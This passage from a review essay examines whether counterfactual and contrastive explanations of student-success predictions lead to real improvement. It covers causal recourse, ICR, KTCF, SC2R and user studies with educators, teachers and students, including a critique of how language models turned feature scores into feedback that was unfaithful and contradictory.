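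*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) addresses this in much the same way as a support does, by defining a counterfactual explanation relative to the variables held fixed. But the applicant still needs to know what will happen if he changes jobs.

Causal recourse tries to answer that question. The method, which Karimi and colleagues developed, recommends actions rather than altered records. It needs a structural causal model whose equations link the features. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe the calculation in three steps:

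1. Work out from the person's record which unrecorded circumstances would have produced it under the equations.
2. Replace the equation of the feature acted on with its new value.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it.

The program then runs the recalculated record through the predictor and searches for the cheapest action that leads to the desired prediction.

For the classmate (0,0,0), this can shorten the advice. Suppose the instructor sets aside time in class for homework, so that the classmate would hand it in if he came. Attendance and homework together form a contrastive set, and he can change both just by coming to class. If the student (1,0,0) would have to skip class to do her homework, the method takes the lost attendance into account and rejects the advice. The model's rule is the same in both cases, but the equations about the students differ, and someone has to supply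 those equations.

### A better prediction and a better chance of passing

The hardest premise to check is that the student's real chance rises when the predicted chance does. This premise can be false even when the model is accurate and its explanation is faithful.

Suppose 200 students attend regularly but did not pass the midterm, and half of them hand in homework. Some of the 200 studied the subject at school, and 90% of these pass the course, compared with 20% of the others. Both rates are the same with or without homework. The students who studied the subject at school are also more likely to hand in homework, making up 80 of the 100 who do and 20 of the 100 who don't.

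In the group that hands in homework, 76% pass (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%). In the other group, 34% pass. A model that predicts "pass" whenever the chance is above one half is therefore right to predict "pass" for the record (1,1,0) and "fail" for (1,0,0). If the student starts handing in homework, the model's prediction will change to "pass", but her chance of passing will still be 34%.

The same two pass rates would occur if both groups had the same background and homework itself raised the chance of passing by 42 percentage points. The model would have the same rule and the solver would find the same contrastive sets, so the instructor cannot tell from any explanation of the model which situation is real.

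In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz applies this distinction to student data. She separates finding the features that matter for a model's prediction from using the model to learn why those features matter in the world. In her view, methods such as LIME and SHAP do only the former, though they can be a starting point for the latter. Her own procedure adds counterfactual examples and then a causal analysis based on theories from social science. The causal analysis is necessary because a change can reverse a prediction without affecting who drops out, as in her artificial data.

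König and colleagues call a changed prediction "acceptance" and a changed outcome "improvement". In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. A visitor with a cough might be admitted if he took cough drops, but he would be just as infectious, because the cough is an effect of the infection. Similarly, if clicks are mainly a sign of interest in the course, a student who clicks more without reading might change the prediction but not the outcome.

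Acceptance has some value for a loan applicant, who gets the loan, but much less for a student, because nobody earns credits from a predicted "pass". It could even harm her. If the college offers tutoring only to students with a predicted "fail", a student who raises her click count without learning anything may lose the help she needs.

A faithful explanation is still useful when it cites a feature that nobody can change. König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation that reflects what the model did. If the college entered the student's midterm result wrongly, her instructor needs to know that the model used it.

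### Recommending what improves the outcome

Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR), the method that König and colleagues propose, puts the real outcome into the causal model next to the prediction. For an action a and a person with the record x, it calculates

γ(a) = P(good outcome after the action | do(a), x)

where do(a) means that someone carries out the action, as opposed to merely observing people who already have the new value. The program then looks for the cheapest action for which γ(a) reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Only causes of the outcome can raise this probability, so the method never recommends treating a symptom.

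The search doesn't require that the existing predictor accept the result. König and colleagues argue that this requirement would be either redundant or unfair, since it could withhold a cheaper way to improve only because the predictor fails to recognize it. They show instead that real improvement usually leads to acceptance if the predictor's average score after the action equals γ. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the share of people accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and the rest at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

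η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 95% and t at one half, at least 90% are accepted.

König and colleagues compared ICR with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse in four simulations. In one, which imitates hiring, a person's experience and degree determine whether they are a senior programmer, which in turn affects their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table gives the share of rejected people whose real outcome was good after they followed the advice. The results for causal recourse and ICR are for the versions tailored to the individual, with a target of 95%.

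| Simulation | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes of the outcome | 41% | 49% | 95% |
| One feature is an effect of the outcome | 17% | 23% | 96% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Covid | 0% | 0% | 95% |

All three methods reversed at least 95% of the predictions in every simulation, so they would have seemed about equally good if judged by the predictions alone. For the programmers, the two older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (saved changes to code), while ICR recommended a degree or more experience. On the simulation's cost scale, ICR's advice scored about 11, compared with about 0.1 for causal recourse.

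The top row shows a risk for instructors even when every feature is a real cause of passing. The predictor accepts anyone with a score above one half, and the older methods stop as soon as a person's score crosses that threshold. About half of these people still have a bad outcome. A student whose prediction changes from "fail" to "pass" may have gone from a 49% chance of passing to a 51% chance.

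ICR's advice also kept working when König and colleagues refitted the predictor, with acceptance falling by at most three percentage points. Between 60% and 100% of the older methods' recommendations still worked too, depending on the simulation and settings, so König and colleagues overstate their results when they write that such advice is unlikely to work on refitted models.

The larger reservation is that the researchers wrote the causal equations themselves and gave them to the method. They acknowledge that such equations are rarely available in practice. A simpler version of ICR needs only a diagram of what causes what, but it assumes that the features and the outcome share no unrecorded causes. The example of the 200 students breaks that assumption, because earlier study at school affects both homework and passing, and the college has no record of it. Given a diagram without this cause,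 the method would attribute the whole difference between 34% and 76% to homework and recommend it.

### Correcting answers that a student has already given

Three recent systems are designed to turn counterfactual examples into advice for students. They focus on ruling out changes that nobody can make, and do much less to show that the changes they recommend would help.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *KTCF*, work with knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether she will get the next exercise right. Their method looks for past wrong answers which, had they been right, would have made the model predict a right answer on a target concept. It minimizes

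−log(predicted chance of a right answer) + λ₁ · number of changed answers + λ₂ · distance of the changed concepts from the target

The distance comes from a map that links related mathematical concepts. The changed concepts become a study plan that ends at the target. A filter allows changes only from wrong to right, since advising a student to unlearn something would make no sense.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 200 students from a large mathematics dataset, all of whom had answered more than 45% of their questions incorrectly. Each student's history had about 200 answers.

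| Method | Desired prediction reached | Answers changed, on average | Right answers made wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 72.5% | 67 | 41 |
| DiCE | 88% | 76 | 35 |
| KTCF, best starting point | 93% | 50 | 0 |
| KTCF, random starting point | 72% | 54 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the filter, but they are still useful because about half or more of the changes that the other two methods proposed would have been absurd as advice. KTCF's higher success rate depends on where the search starts. The other methods started from random answers, and KTCF did no better than Wachter's method when it also started from random answers. Kim and colleagues also varied the starting points for all three methods and found KTCF the least sensitive to them.

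However, their definition of "actionable" is narrow. A student can't change an answer she gave last month. She can practice the concept again, but this adds new answers to the end of her history and leaves the old wrong ones in place. The model might give a different prediction for that longer history, which the published tests don't include, so even the claim about the model is unproven for the study plan.

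The order of topics in a plan also needs care. For a student who had trouble telling leap years from other years, KTCF chose related topics such as calendar cycles and remainders after division, while the other methods added topics like magic squares. Kim and colleagues measure a plan's "study burden" by the distance between its concepts on the map, which was 26 for KTCF, 66 for Wachter's method and 79 for DiCE. But the links on the map have no direction, so they don't show which of two neighboring topics a student should learn first. The distance also doesn't measure hours or effort. Kim and colleagues leave the effect on learning to a future user study.

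### Plans that fit the calendar

*From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (Le, Abel and Laforge, 2026) focuses on whether a student has the time and materials to follow the advice. The system predicts, 14 or 7 days ahead, whether an Open University student will pass the next assessment. An optimizer then assembles the least demanding plan that would raise the predicted chance of passing above a threshold, using actions such as reviewing quizzes, revisiting pages or attending a support session. A rule checker rejects plans that run past the deadline, exceed a limit on total effort or change something fixed about the student. Another check tests whether each activity is available on the planned days.

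The optimizer produced 127,972 plans, all of which reached the desired prediction and passed the basic checks. On average, a plan had 1.1 actions and raised the predicted chance by 38 percentage points. In a separate test on 200 cases, Le and colleagues switched on the availability check, and one plan in eight failed it. This is good evidence that advice can look possible even when the timetable rules it out.

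A reader can't tell how much extra work a typical plan involved. No single action in the published list has a cost above 3, yet the average plan had a cost of 10.4, so the optimizer must have used larger increases in activity than the list shows, or different costs.

There is also a timing problem, similar to the one in KTCF. The 14-day model learned from clicks made no later than two weeks before the assessment. The recommended clicks come later, but the program scores a plan by adding them to the earlier counts, as if the student had already made them. The model has no data on whether a click in the last two weeks is worth as much as an earlier one.

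The plans also became much less stable when the model was retrained, with a stability score of 0.228, compared with 0.656 under small changes to the student's data. If the score is the share of plans that still reach the desired prediction, more than three-quarters would fail after retraining. Le and colleagues state that their evaluation used only past data and doesn't show that following a plan would improve a student's results.

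### One piece of advice for a whole group

An instructor with 300 students may prefer a few shared recommendations. *Group Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adapts an algorithm by Warren and colleagues to Open University click data. The program groups students by activity and uses DiCE to find which feature changes most often reverse the prediction within a group. It then takes values for those features from students with the better prediction, substitutes them into every record in the group, and keeps the substitution that reverses the most predictions.

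The paper reports that this can "recover" 99.3% of the students at risk of failing, meaning that their altered records get a better prediction. The group advice changes more features than individual advice does, but by smaller amounts, which the paper takes as a sign that it would be easier to follow. The paper calls clicks actionable and easy to alter, but leaves it to later research to turn the advice into something educators could do. The advice could fail at that step, because students can easily click more without learning more.

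The method has another drawback when applied to the invented model. Suppose the student (1,0,0) and the classmate (0,0,0) are in the same group. Changing homework reverses only the student's prediction, while changing the midterm reverses both predictions. A program that maximizes coverage would choose the midterm and report that it had recovered the whole group, although neither student can retake the midterm.

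### From a risk score to an intervention

*Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with 15 education researchers and practitioners, who each discussed a published paper that applied machine learning to education. Twelve of them pointed to a gap between the prediction and anything a school could do with it. One professor said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." Another interviewee said that a public school would find it difficult to use even a reliable warning if the school couldn't find good teachers for the students concerned.

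Several interviewees thought risk scores would do harm if schools passed them on directly. A student who learns that she is "at risk" may feel stigmatized and lose motivation. A teacher with limited time might spend it on students who are predicted to graduate, and parents might invest less in a child. A school might steer students toward what it thinks they can achieve, or watch them more closely without their knowledge.

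These are informed expectations about how people would react, not observations of what happened. The interviewees also came from the researchers' professional networks. But their concern applies to contrastive explanations as well as to bare scores. The question "Why 'fail' rather than 'pass'?" already contains the prediction that the student will fail, so an instructor who shares the explanation also shares the label.

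The interviewees preferred information that leads to a conversation about something specific. One contrasted telling a student that she is in the 10th percentile with telling her that people are worried because she has been absent a lot. Another cared more about what would help struggling students than about whether demographic or behavioral features mattered more to a model. A contrastive explanation that names homework or attendance fits these preferences better than a score does and is easier to act on, but it isn't evidence that the action works.

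The paper also cites recent studies in which interventions aimed at students with high predicted risk had no statistically significant effect. Such a result doesn't show where the argument failed. The students may not have changed their behavior, or they may have changed it without benefit.

Six of the interviewees stressed that someone has to test the intervention itself. To test help with homework, a college could take the students whose explanation names homework, offer help to a randomly chosen half and compare the two halves' pass rates. Among the invented students who attend but hand in no homework, about 34% of each half would pass, even if everyone offered help started handing in homework and the model changed all their predictions to "pass".

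## What instructors and other users conclude from the features they are shown

An explanation misleads its reader if it makes her believe something false about the model or the world, or choose a worse action than she otherwise would have. Researchers can test for each of these. Suppose the instructor of the student (1,0,0) reads only that the model would have predicted "pass" if the student had handed in homework.

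- To test her beliefs about the model, a researcher can ask what it would predict for other records. If she takes homework to be enough for anyone, she will wrongly answer "pass" for (0,1,0). If she takes it to be the only route, she will wrongly answer "fail" for (1,0,1).
- To test her beliefs about the world, the researcher can ask what share of students like this one would pass the course if they began handing in homework. In the earlier example of 200 students, the right answer is 34%, but an instructor who has seen the pass rates of the two groups may well answer 76%.
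- To test her actions, the researcher can give her one free hour to spend on homework reminders or on tutoring, and then see how the students do.

Each test needs a comparison group of instructors who read no explanation, because many people already think that homework helps. An explanation has not misled someone who would have given the same wrong answer without it.

By this definition, a faithful explanation can mislead, as the homework sentence might. Whether an instructor likes or trusts an explanation is a separate matter, since either way she may answer every question correctly or get them all wrong.

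Most studies in education have measured trust or preference. Swamy, Du and colleagues asked university educators which of several explanations they agreed with (*Trusting the Explainers*, 2023). Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, includes interviews with learning scientists about conflicting explanations and a survey in which teachers rated explanations. Swamy, Romano and colleagues asked students which explanations they preferred (*iLLuMinaTE*, 2025). Two other studies scored people's judgments. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested people on choosing exercises (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025), and Wei, Wang and colleagues tested trainee teachers on judging what students know (*Beyond Scores*, 2026).

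| Participants | Trust or preference | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 educators | which of three explanations they agreed with most | not tested, though one explanation was false | ideas for a course, not tried out |
| 15 learning scientists | which sources they trusted | not tested | features they would act on, with no right answer |
| 56 teachers | ratings of four explanations | not tested | none |
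| 114 students | preferred explanation and ratings | not tested | chosen from a list, with a simulated effect |
| 628 online participants | ratings of their own competence and of the AI | skill at choosing exercises | choices of exercise |
| 21 trainee teachers | questionnaires about their own thinking | estimates of students' knowledge | none |

None of these studies tracked whether real students did better. The educators and the 114 students also judged explanations that the researchers had not tested for faithfulness to the model.

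### Which explanation the educators trusted

Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 educators for 30 to 45 minutes each, and used the first five interviews as a pilot. The other 21 educators taught technical subjects at universities in several countries. Each imagined teaching a course while a colleague taught a related one. Ten of them considered a programming course in two forms, an open online course and a flipped classroom, in which students watch the lectures before class. The other eleven considered two online courses, one on numerical analysis and one on geomatics.

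In the interviews, the educators first chose, from a list of 11 or 8 features, the two that they thought best indicated success in each course and the two that best indicated failure. They then looked at three charts with features marked as signs of passing or failing and said which chart they agreed with most. Finally, they saw which features differed most in importance between the two courses and suggested how to change a course in response.

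The interviewers told them that all three charts came from state-of-the-art methods. Two did, LIME and SHAP. The third was a control, which the researchers call a confounder. They had taken an explanation from CEM and deliberately switched features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The charts had no method names, and their order varied. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of educators:

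| Course | SHAP | LIME | Altered CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| All choices | 17 | 13 | 12 |

The altered chart received 12 of the 42 choices (29%), slightly less than the third expected from random picking. So the educators as a group could hardly tell the deliberately wrong explanation from the other two. This is the closest the study comes to showing that an explanation misled anyone about a model, but it doesn't show it, because the educators had to pick the chart they agreed with most and could do so without believing it. We also can't count the 30 choices of SHAP and LIME as correct, since nobody knows whether those charts were faithful.

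Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses. They couldn't see which method had produced which chart, so they could judge only whether the features made sense for each course.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that educators trusted the explanations that fitted what they already believed, but their figures give this little support. In only about 26% of cases did the features an educator first picked match the chart she later trusted, including the direction. The match rate might still be higher than for the two charts she rejected, but the paper doesn't report those rates. Educators may have trusted a chart for another reason, such as being easy to read.

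According to the published procedure, the interviewers in the numerical analysis scenario described numerical analysis as a course with few quizzes and geomatics as one with many. In the course data, however, numerical analysis has 9.1 quizzes per video and geomatics has 3.9. If the interviewers did say this, the educators compared the charts with an incorrect description of the courses.

### Ideas from a chart

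Although the educators disagreed about which chart to trust, 18 of the 21 suggested at least one way to improve a course. They proposed reordering the material, spreading problems more evenly, shortening videos and sending reminders. They also rated the list of differences between the two courses about 4 out of 5 for believability, on average. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations are useful for course design even when people doubt them.

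That may be right, but the study had no comparison group that considered the same course without charts. Experienced teachers can probably suggest shorter videos or better-spaced problems without seeing any. Nobody tested the ideas either.

Several educators inferred how students behaved from a feature's importance score. For the second pair of courses, the list of failure indicators included the time students took per correct quiz answer, and marked it as important at the end of the course. The educators reasoned that students were taking longer toward the end because the quizzes went straight to complex questions. They recommended easier questions as a warm-up, which may be good teaching. But the list showed only that the feature's importance score differed between the two courses, and contained no evidence that students had slowed down, or why.

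The educators also found it hard to accept that the charts didn't support simple causal statements. The charts showed that time spent on videos was important for passing students, but not whether more time was better. Some educators asked to see how a feature's values were distributed, which would have helped them tell whether higher values were better, but not whether the feature affected the outcome.

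### Acting on a source one doesn't trust

Swamy's thesis examines a more difficult case, in which two sources disagree about the same student. She and her co-workers interviewed 20 learning scientists, five of them in a pilot, who had all taught and done research for more than five years. The scientists first rated how important it was for explanations to be consistent. Their average rating was 3.7 out of 5 when they imagined tutoring one student, 4.5 for a middle-school teacher and 4.8 for a principal. On average, they rated consistency only about 0.1 points higher than the other qualities.

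In the main part, the 15 remaining participants imagined teaching more than 100 students, with either two teaching assistants or two models to help them identify who was struggling. The models had the same design and the same accuracy, 96.65%, and the interviewers explained that the models had the same information as the assistants. There were three invented students:

- For student 1, the sources agreed on the prediction and gave slightly different reasons.
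- For student 2, they gave completely different reasons, and one source's reasons were easier to act on.
- For student 3, they disagreed about both the prediction and the reasons.

As the disagreement grew, participants trusted fewer of the models but trusted the assistants as much as before. All 15 participants could believe that two assistants would agree about a student for different reasons, but three could not believe this of two models with the same design.

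*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* describes networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They were about equally accurate, but the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) gave the total time spent on videos in week 10 a score of 0 for one network and 0.34 for another. Each score could be faithful to its own network, so an instructor may be mistaken if she concludes from such a conflict that one explanation must be false. She would be right to conclude that the explanations are better evidence about the two networks than about why her student is struggling.

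Participants also chose which features to act on. About 80% of the features they chose from the assistants came from an assistant they trusted. With the models, some participants acted on a reason from a model they had said they did not trust. This can be sensible, because an instructor can check some reasons herself, such as how many answers a student got right, even if she does not trust the model. More than five participants said they preferred reasons in the form of quantities they could confirm for themselves.

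Participants' choices of which reasons to act on hardly depended on whether the reasons came from assistants or models. In both cases, the two most popular reasons were a low number of correct answers and a low number of attempted problems. Participants seem to have chosen from the explanations according to their own views on teaching. For student 2, 11 of the 15 participants trusted the assistant with the more practical reasons, yet only 16 of the 31 features they chose came from that assistant.

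This study shows that measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring what people do. It can't show whether those actions were good, because the students were fictional and no choice was right or wrong. It also shows how easily people bring in their own assumptions. Six of the 15 said that the models lacked a complete picture of the student, although the interviewers had given the assistants and the models the same information.

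### Short explanations and hidden selections

The thesis also includes a survey of 56 teachers, who rated explanations of predictions about four students in an online course. Swamy and her co-workers had developed a model in which one network selects a few features for each student and a second network predicts from those alone. On the education data, the model used about 10% of the 45 features. The teachers rated its explanations 3.8 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.4 and 3.2 for two other interpretable models, one of them a neural additive model. They preferred its short explanations for usefulness, trustworthiness and actionability, but not for completeness.

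The explanations are faithful in one respect, because the prediction uses only the features shown. But the network that selects those features is itself a black box, like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example. Suppose a selector selects "hands in no homework" for students who enrolled late and something else for everyone else. A teacher who saw the homework feature would not learn that it was selected because the student enrolled late.

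*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* acknowledges that the explanations could mislead in this way. It defends the hidden selection by arguing that teachers can act on the selected features, but not on the reason for selecting them. That is usually true when the goal is to advise a student, but less so when an instructor wants to check whether the model treats late enrollers fairly. The survey couldn't detect the problem because it asked teachers whether an explanation was useful for understanding the prediction, not what they had understood.

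### Letting a language model choose the reasons

Charts of feature scores are hard for most people to read, so Swamy and colleagues had language models turn them into written feedback for students. Their system, iLLuMinaTE, works in four steps:

1. A neural network predicts from the first five weeks of an online course whether a student will pass.
2. LIME, CEM or MC-LIME identifies important features.
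3. A language model receives the prediction, the features, the student's values and a description of the course, and writes a report on the reasons.
4. The language model shortens the report to at most 200 words of feedback in the tone of a friendly professor, with two recommended actions.

In the third step, the language model follows one of eight instructions, most of them derived from theories of how people explain things. One is to prefer causes that are abnormal, recent and under the student's control. Another is to restate the question as "Why P rather than Q?" and look for causes of P that are absent from the history of Q, which is close to Lipton's Difference Condition.

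CEM selects some features out of many, and the language model then selects among those. The language model's selection can go wrong even if CEM's was faithful.

Swamy and colleagues generated 21,915 texts with three language models from 2024 and checked them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text drew only on the explainer's results. Experts answered the questions for 315 texts, and GPT-4o, one of the three models, answered them for the rest after agreeing with the experts about 95% of the time on a sample. Overall scores were above 80% for every instruction, but with the plain contrastive instruction ("why this rather than that?"), the language models often added reasons of their own. Only 45% to 65% of these texts kept to the explainer's results, depending on the explainer. A longer version of the instruction, which explained what a fact and a foil are and how to pick a foil,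 raised this to at least 98%.

These questions test whether the text matches the explainer's output, but not whether that output matches the network, so a text could pass every check and still be unfaithful to the prediction.

### What the students preferred

In the user study, 114 university students imagined that the explanations described their own performance in three courses. They repeatedly chose among four explanations, three from iLLuMinaTE and one more traditional display from LIME, CEM or MC-LIME. Swamy and colleagues report that students preferred iLLuMinaTE 89.5% of the time, clearly more than the 75% expected from random choice. Students rated the usefulness of the traditional displays at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for the contrastive texts.

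This is a real benefit, because students can't use feedback they can't read. But the study doesn't show why people preferred the iLLuMinaTE versions. These were written in plain language and recommended specific actions, and people might prefer them for that alone, whichever features they named.

The students then picked one of ten actions for the following week. They most often chose to study more regularly or attempt more problems, and least often chose to answer quizzes faster. To estimate the effect, the researchers increased the matching features in simulated student records and ran them through a network that predicts success from six weeks of data. Predicted performance rose by 14% to 21% on average, depending on the explainer, and by 28% for contrastive texts.

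This shows only that the chosen actions would change a prediction, though Swamy and colleagues describe it as evidence that the explanations can improve student performance. A prediction can change without any change in who passes, as in the example of the 200 students. Even to test the effect on predictions, the chosen actions need to be compared with actions picked at random from the same list, since more recorded activity may raise the prediction no matter who chose the actions or why.

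### A student who was almost certain to pass

An example in the appendix to *iLLuMinaTE* shows what can go wrong when scores are turned into text. The network predicted with 99.74% confidence that a student would pass a digital signal processing course. CEM gave its highest score to the number of online sessions in week 5. The student's value for that feature was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest for any student in any week. All three language models received this information, along with an instruction to look for abnormal causes.

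Gemma 2's explanation for the predicted pass was the low number of sessions. GPT-4o's response also described the student's engagement as abnormally low and recommended more sessions and videos. Llama 3's explanation for the same prediction was the student's high engagement, including a high number of sessions.

The feedback for the student was just as contradictory. GPT-4o's version called the low engagement in weeks 4 and 5 "concerning", while Llama 3's praised the student for participating actively and suggested keeping it up. At least one of these would mislead the student about how her work compares with other people's.

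Gemma 2 called the value low compared with the average, but the published prompt doesn't include an average. A few very active students can stretch such a scale so far that most of the others score below 0.1. GPT-4o called the value low compared with the importance of the feature, which makes no sense because the two numbers measure different things. The data only support a comparison with the student's own earlier weeks, when her value was 0.17 (week 3) and 0.18 (week 4).

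The direction of the explanation is a deeper problem. A contrastive explanation of this prediction should answer "Why 'pass' rather than 'fail'?", and having few sessions would normally count toward a "fail". The prompt described CEM as a search for changes that turn failure into success, but the model had already predicted a "pass" for this student, so CEM would have looked for changes that turn "pass" into "fail".

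If the search could only add to the record, as in the original version of CEM, the high score means that more sessions would have helped to change the prediction to "fail". The low number of sessions would then be a faithful, if strange, reason for the "pass", and following GPT-4o's advice would push the prediction toward "fail". If the search could also remove activity, the score might instead mean that even fewer sessions would have led to a "fail". The score has no sign, so it fits either reading, and the language models' interpretations were guesses.

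A simpler version of the same mistake can arise with the invented model, which predicts "pass" for a classmate with the record (1,1,0) because he attends and hands in homework. If most of the class passed the midterm, he is unusual in not having passed it. A language model that tends to cite abnormal causes could therefore explain his predicted "pass" by his midterm result, the one feature that counts against it. That explanation of the prediction would be false, even though the statement about his record would be true and the advice to revise the midterm material might be good.

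A text like this could easily pass the checks described above. The four general questions cover whether it uses the data, keeps to the explainer's results, gets the prediction right and refers to the course. None of them checks whether a value the text calls high is high, or whether the named cause points toward the prediction.

It is uncertain how much harm this error would cause. A student who is nearly sure to pass loses little by logging in more often, and the feedback as a whole was encouraging. The same error would do more harm in feedback to a student who is about to fail and has time for only one change.

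### Explanations that start from the reader's likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues provide the best evidence that contrastive explanations can help people. They were concerned that people who rely on AI advice don't get better at the task, even when the advice comes with reasons. They suggest this is partly because most explanations justify the AI's choice without addressing what the reader was thinking.

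The participants chose the best exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, does little physical activity, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of pilates: its intensity, its effect on muscles and flexibility, and its setting. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

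To produce such an explanation, a program must predict what the reader would choose. Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on earlier human decisions to make this prediction, which they used as the foil. Another component finds how the two exercises differ, and a language model puts the differences into words. The language model has less freedom than in iLLuMinaTE because the program has already determined which differences matter and which exercise each one favors.

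The experiment assigned 628 people to five groups:

- no AI help
- a recommendation with an ordinary explanation
- a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil
- a contrastive explanation with a randomly chosen foil
- a contrastive explanation shown after the person had chosen, with that choice as the foil

People who received contrastive explanations with the predicted foil improved their own decision-making significantly more than those who received ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. The random foil led to less improvement than the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using the person's actual choice as the foil had no significant advantage over predicting that choice, and people felt less competent and less independent.

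The random-foil group also received false information. Their screens looked the same as those for the predicted foil, so they read that many people would choose an exercise the program had picked at random. By the definition above, this could mislead them about what other people would choose, but the reasons for preferring the AI's choice could still be sound. The experiment therefore separates two things a contrastive explanation can get wrong, the foil and the difference.

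The most useful idea for an instructor is the choice of foil. A pass-or-fail prediction has only one possible foil, but an instructor often chooses among several options. A system that recommends tutoring could anticipate that the instructor will first think of sending a homework reminder, and explain why tutoring would be better for the student.

Such an explanation, however, would need reasons that are true of the student as well as the model. In the exercise task, a kinesiologist had helped design the rule that scores how well each exercise suits each person. Pilates does improve flexibility, so a person who learned the AI's reasons also learned something about exercise. Nothing guarantees that a student model's reasons are also true of students. If homework is only a sign of earlier study, a clear contrastive explanation could teach instructors a false rule just as effectively.

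Buçinca and colleagues also measured only short-term effects. They leave open whether people keep the skill once the AI is gone.

### Trainee teachers and the model's own estimates

Wei and colleagues tested explanations with 21 trainee teachers in China, who looked at high school students' answers to mathematics questions and judged how well each student had mastered the underlying concepts. The researchers had designed the system, called XIA, after interviewing seven experienced teachers. All seven wanted to know how an AI had reached its assessment, and six said they would challenge it if it conflicted with their own.

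XIA offers two kinds of explanation, but names them differently from this report. Its "contrastive explanation" is a counterfactual example. A student who answers question 1 correctly and questions 2 and 3 wrongly gets an estimated mastery of 40%. If the student had answered only question 2 correctly, the estimate would be 34%, which shows that question 1 counts for more than question 2. Its "counterfactual explanation" starts from the result. If the system estimates 52% and the teacher thinks 34% is closer, XIA shows the answers that a student at 34% would most likely give. In the published example, all three are wrong.

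Both explanations come from running the model, so they are faithful in the sense that the model does produce these outputs. The first shows an estimate of 34% with one right answer and the second shows it with none, which could confuse a teacher who sees them side by side. The explanations are consistent because a weak student will probably get each question wrong but may still get one right. A teacher who took the likely answers for the only possible ones would form a false belief about the model, even though both explanations are correct.

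The trainees worked in three groups of seven. One group had no tool, one had statistics such as question difficulty and class averages, and one had both the statistics and the explanations. Wei and colleagues report preliminary evidence that XIA reduced judgment errors and encouraged trainees to reflect on how they assess students. In interviews, trainees also moved from relying on scores toward reasoning from the evidence in a student's answers. These are worthwhile changes in a future teacher, but the groups were very small and the study lasted only one session.

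The measure of error needs caution because it relies on estimates of mastery from the same kind of model that XIA explains. A trainee who learns to match the model's estimates will make fewer "errors" by this measure, even where the model is wrong about the student. The researchers used estimates because nobody can observe mastery directly, and they based them on a larger set of answers, about 25 per concept for each student. They checked that students with higher estimates had also answered more questions correctly, which they describe as supporting evidence rather than proof.

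The result suggests that the explanations helped trainees predict the model's conclusions more accurately, which is one part of the definition. Another part is whether the trainees' beliefs about the students became more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to compare the trainees' judgments with something the model did not produce, such as the students' answers in a later interview or test.
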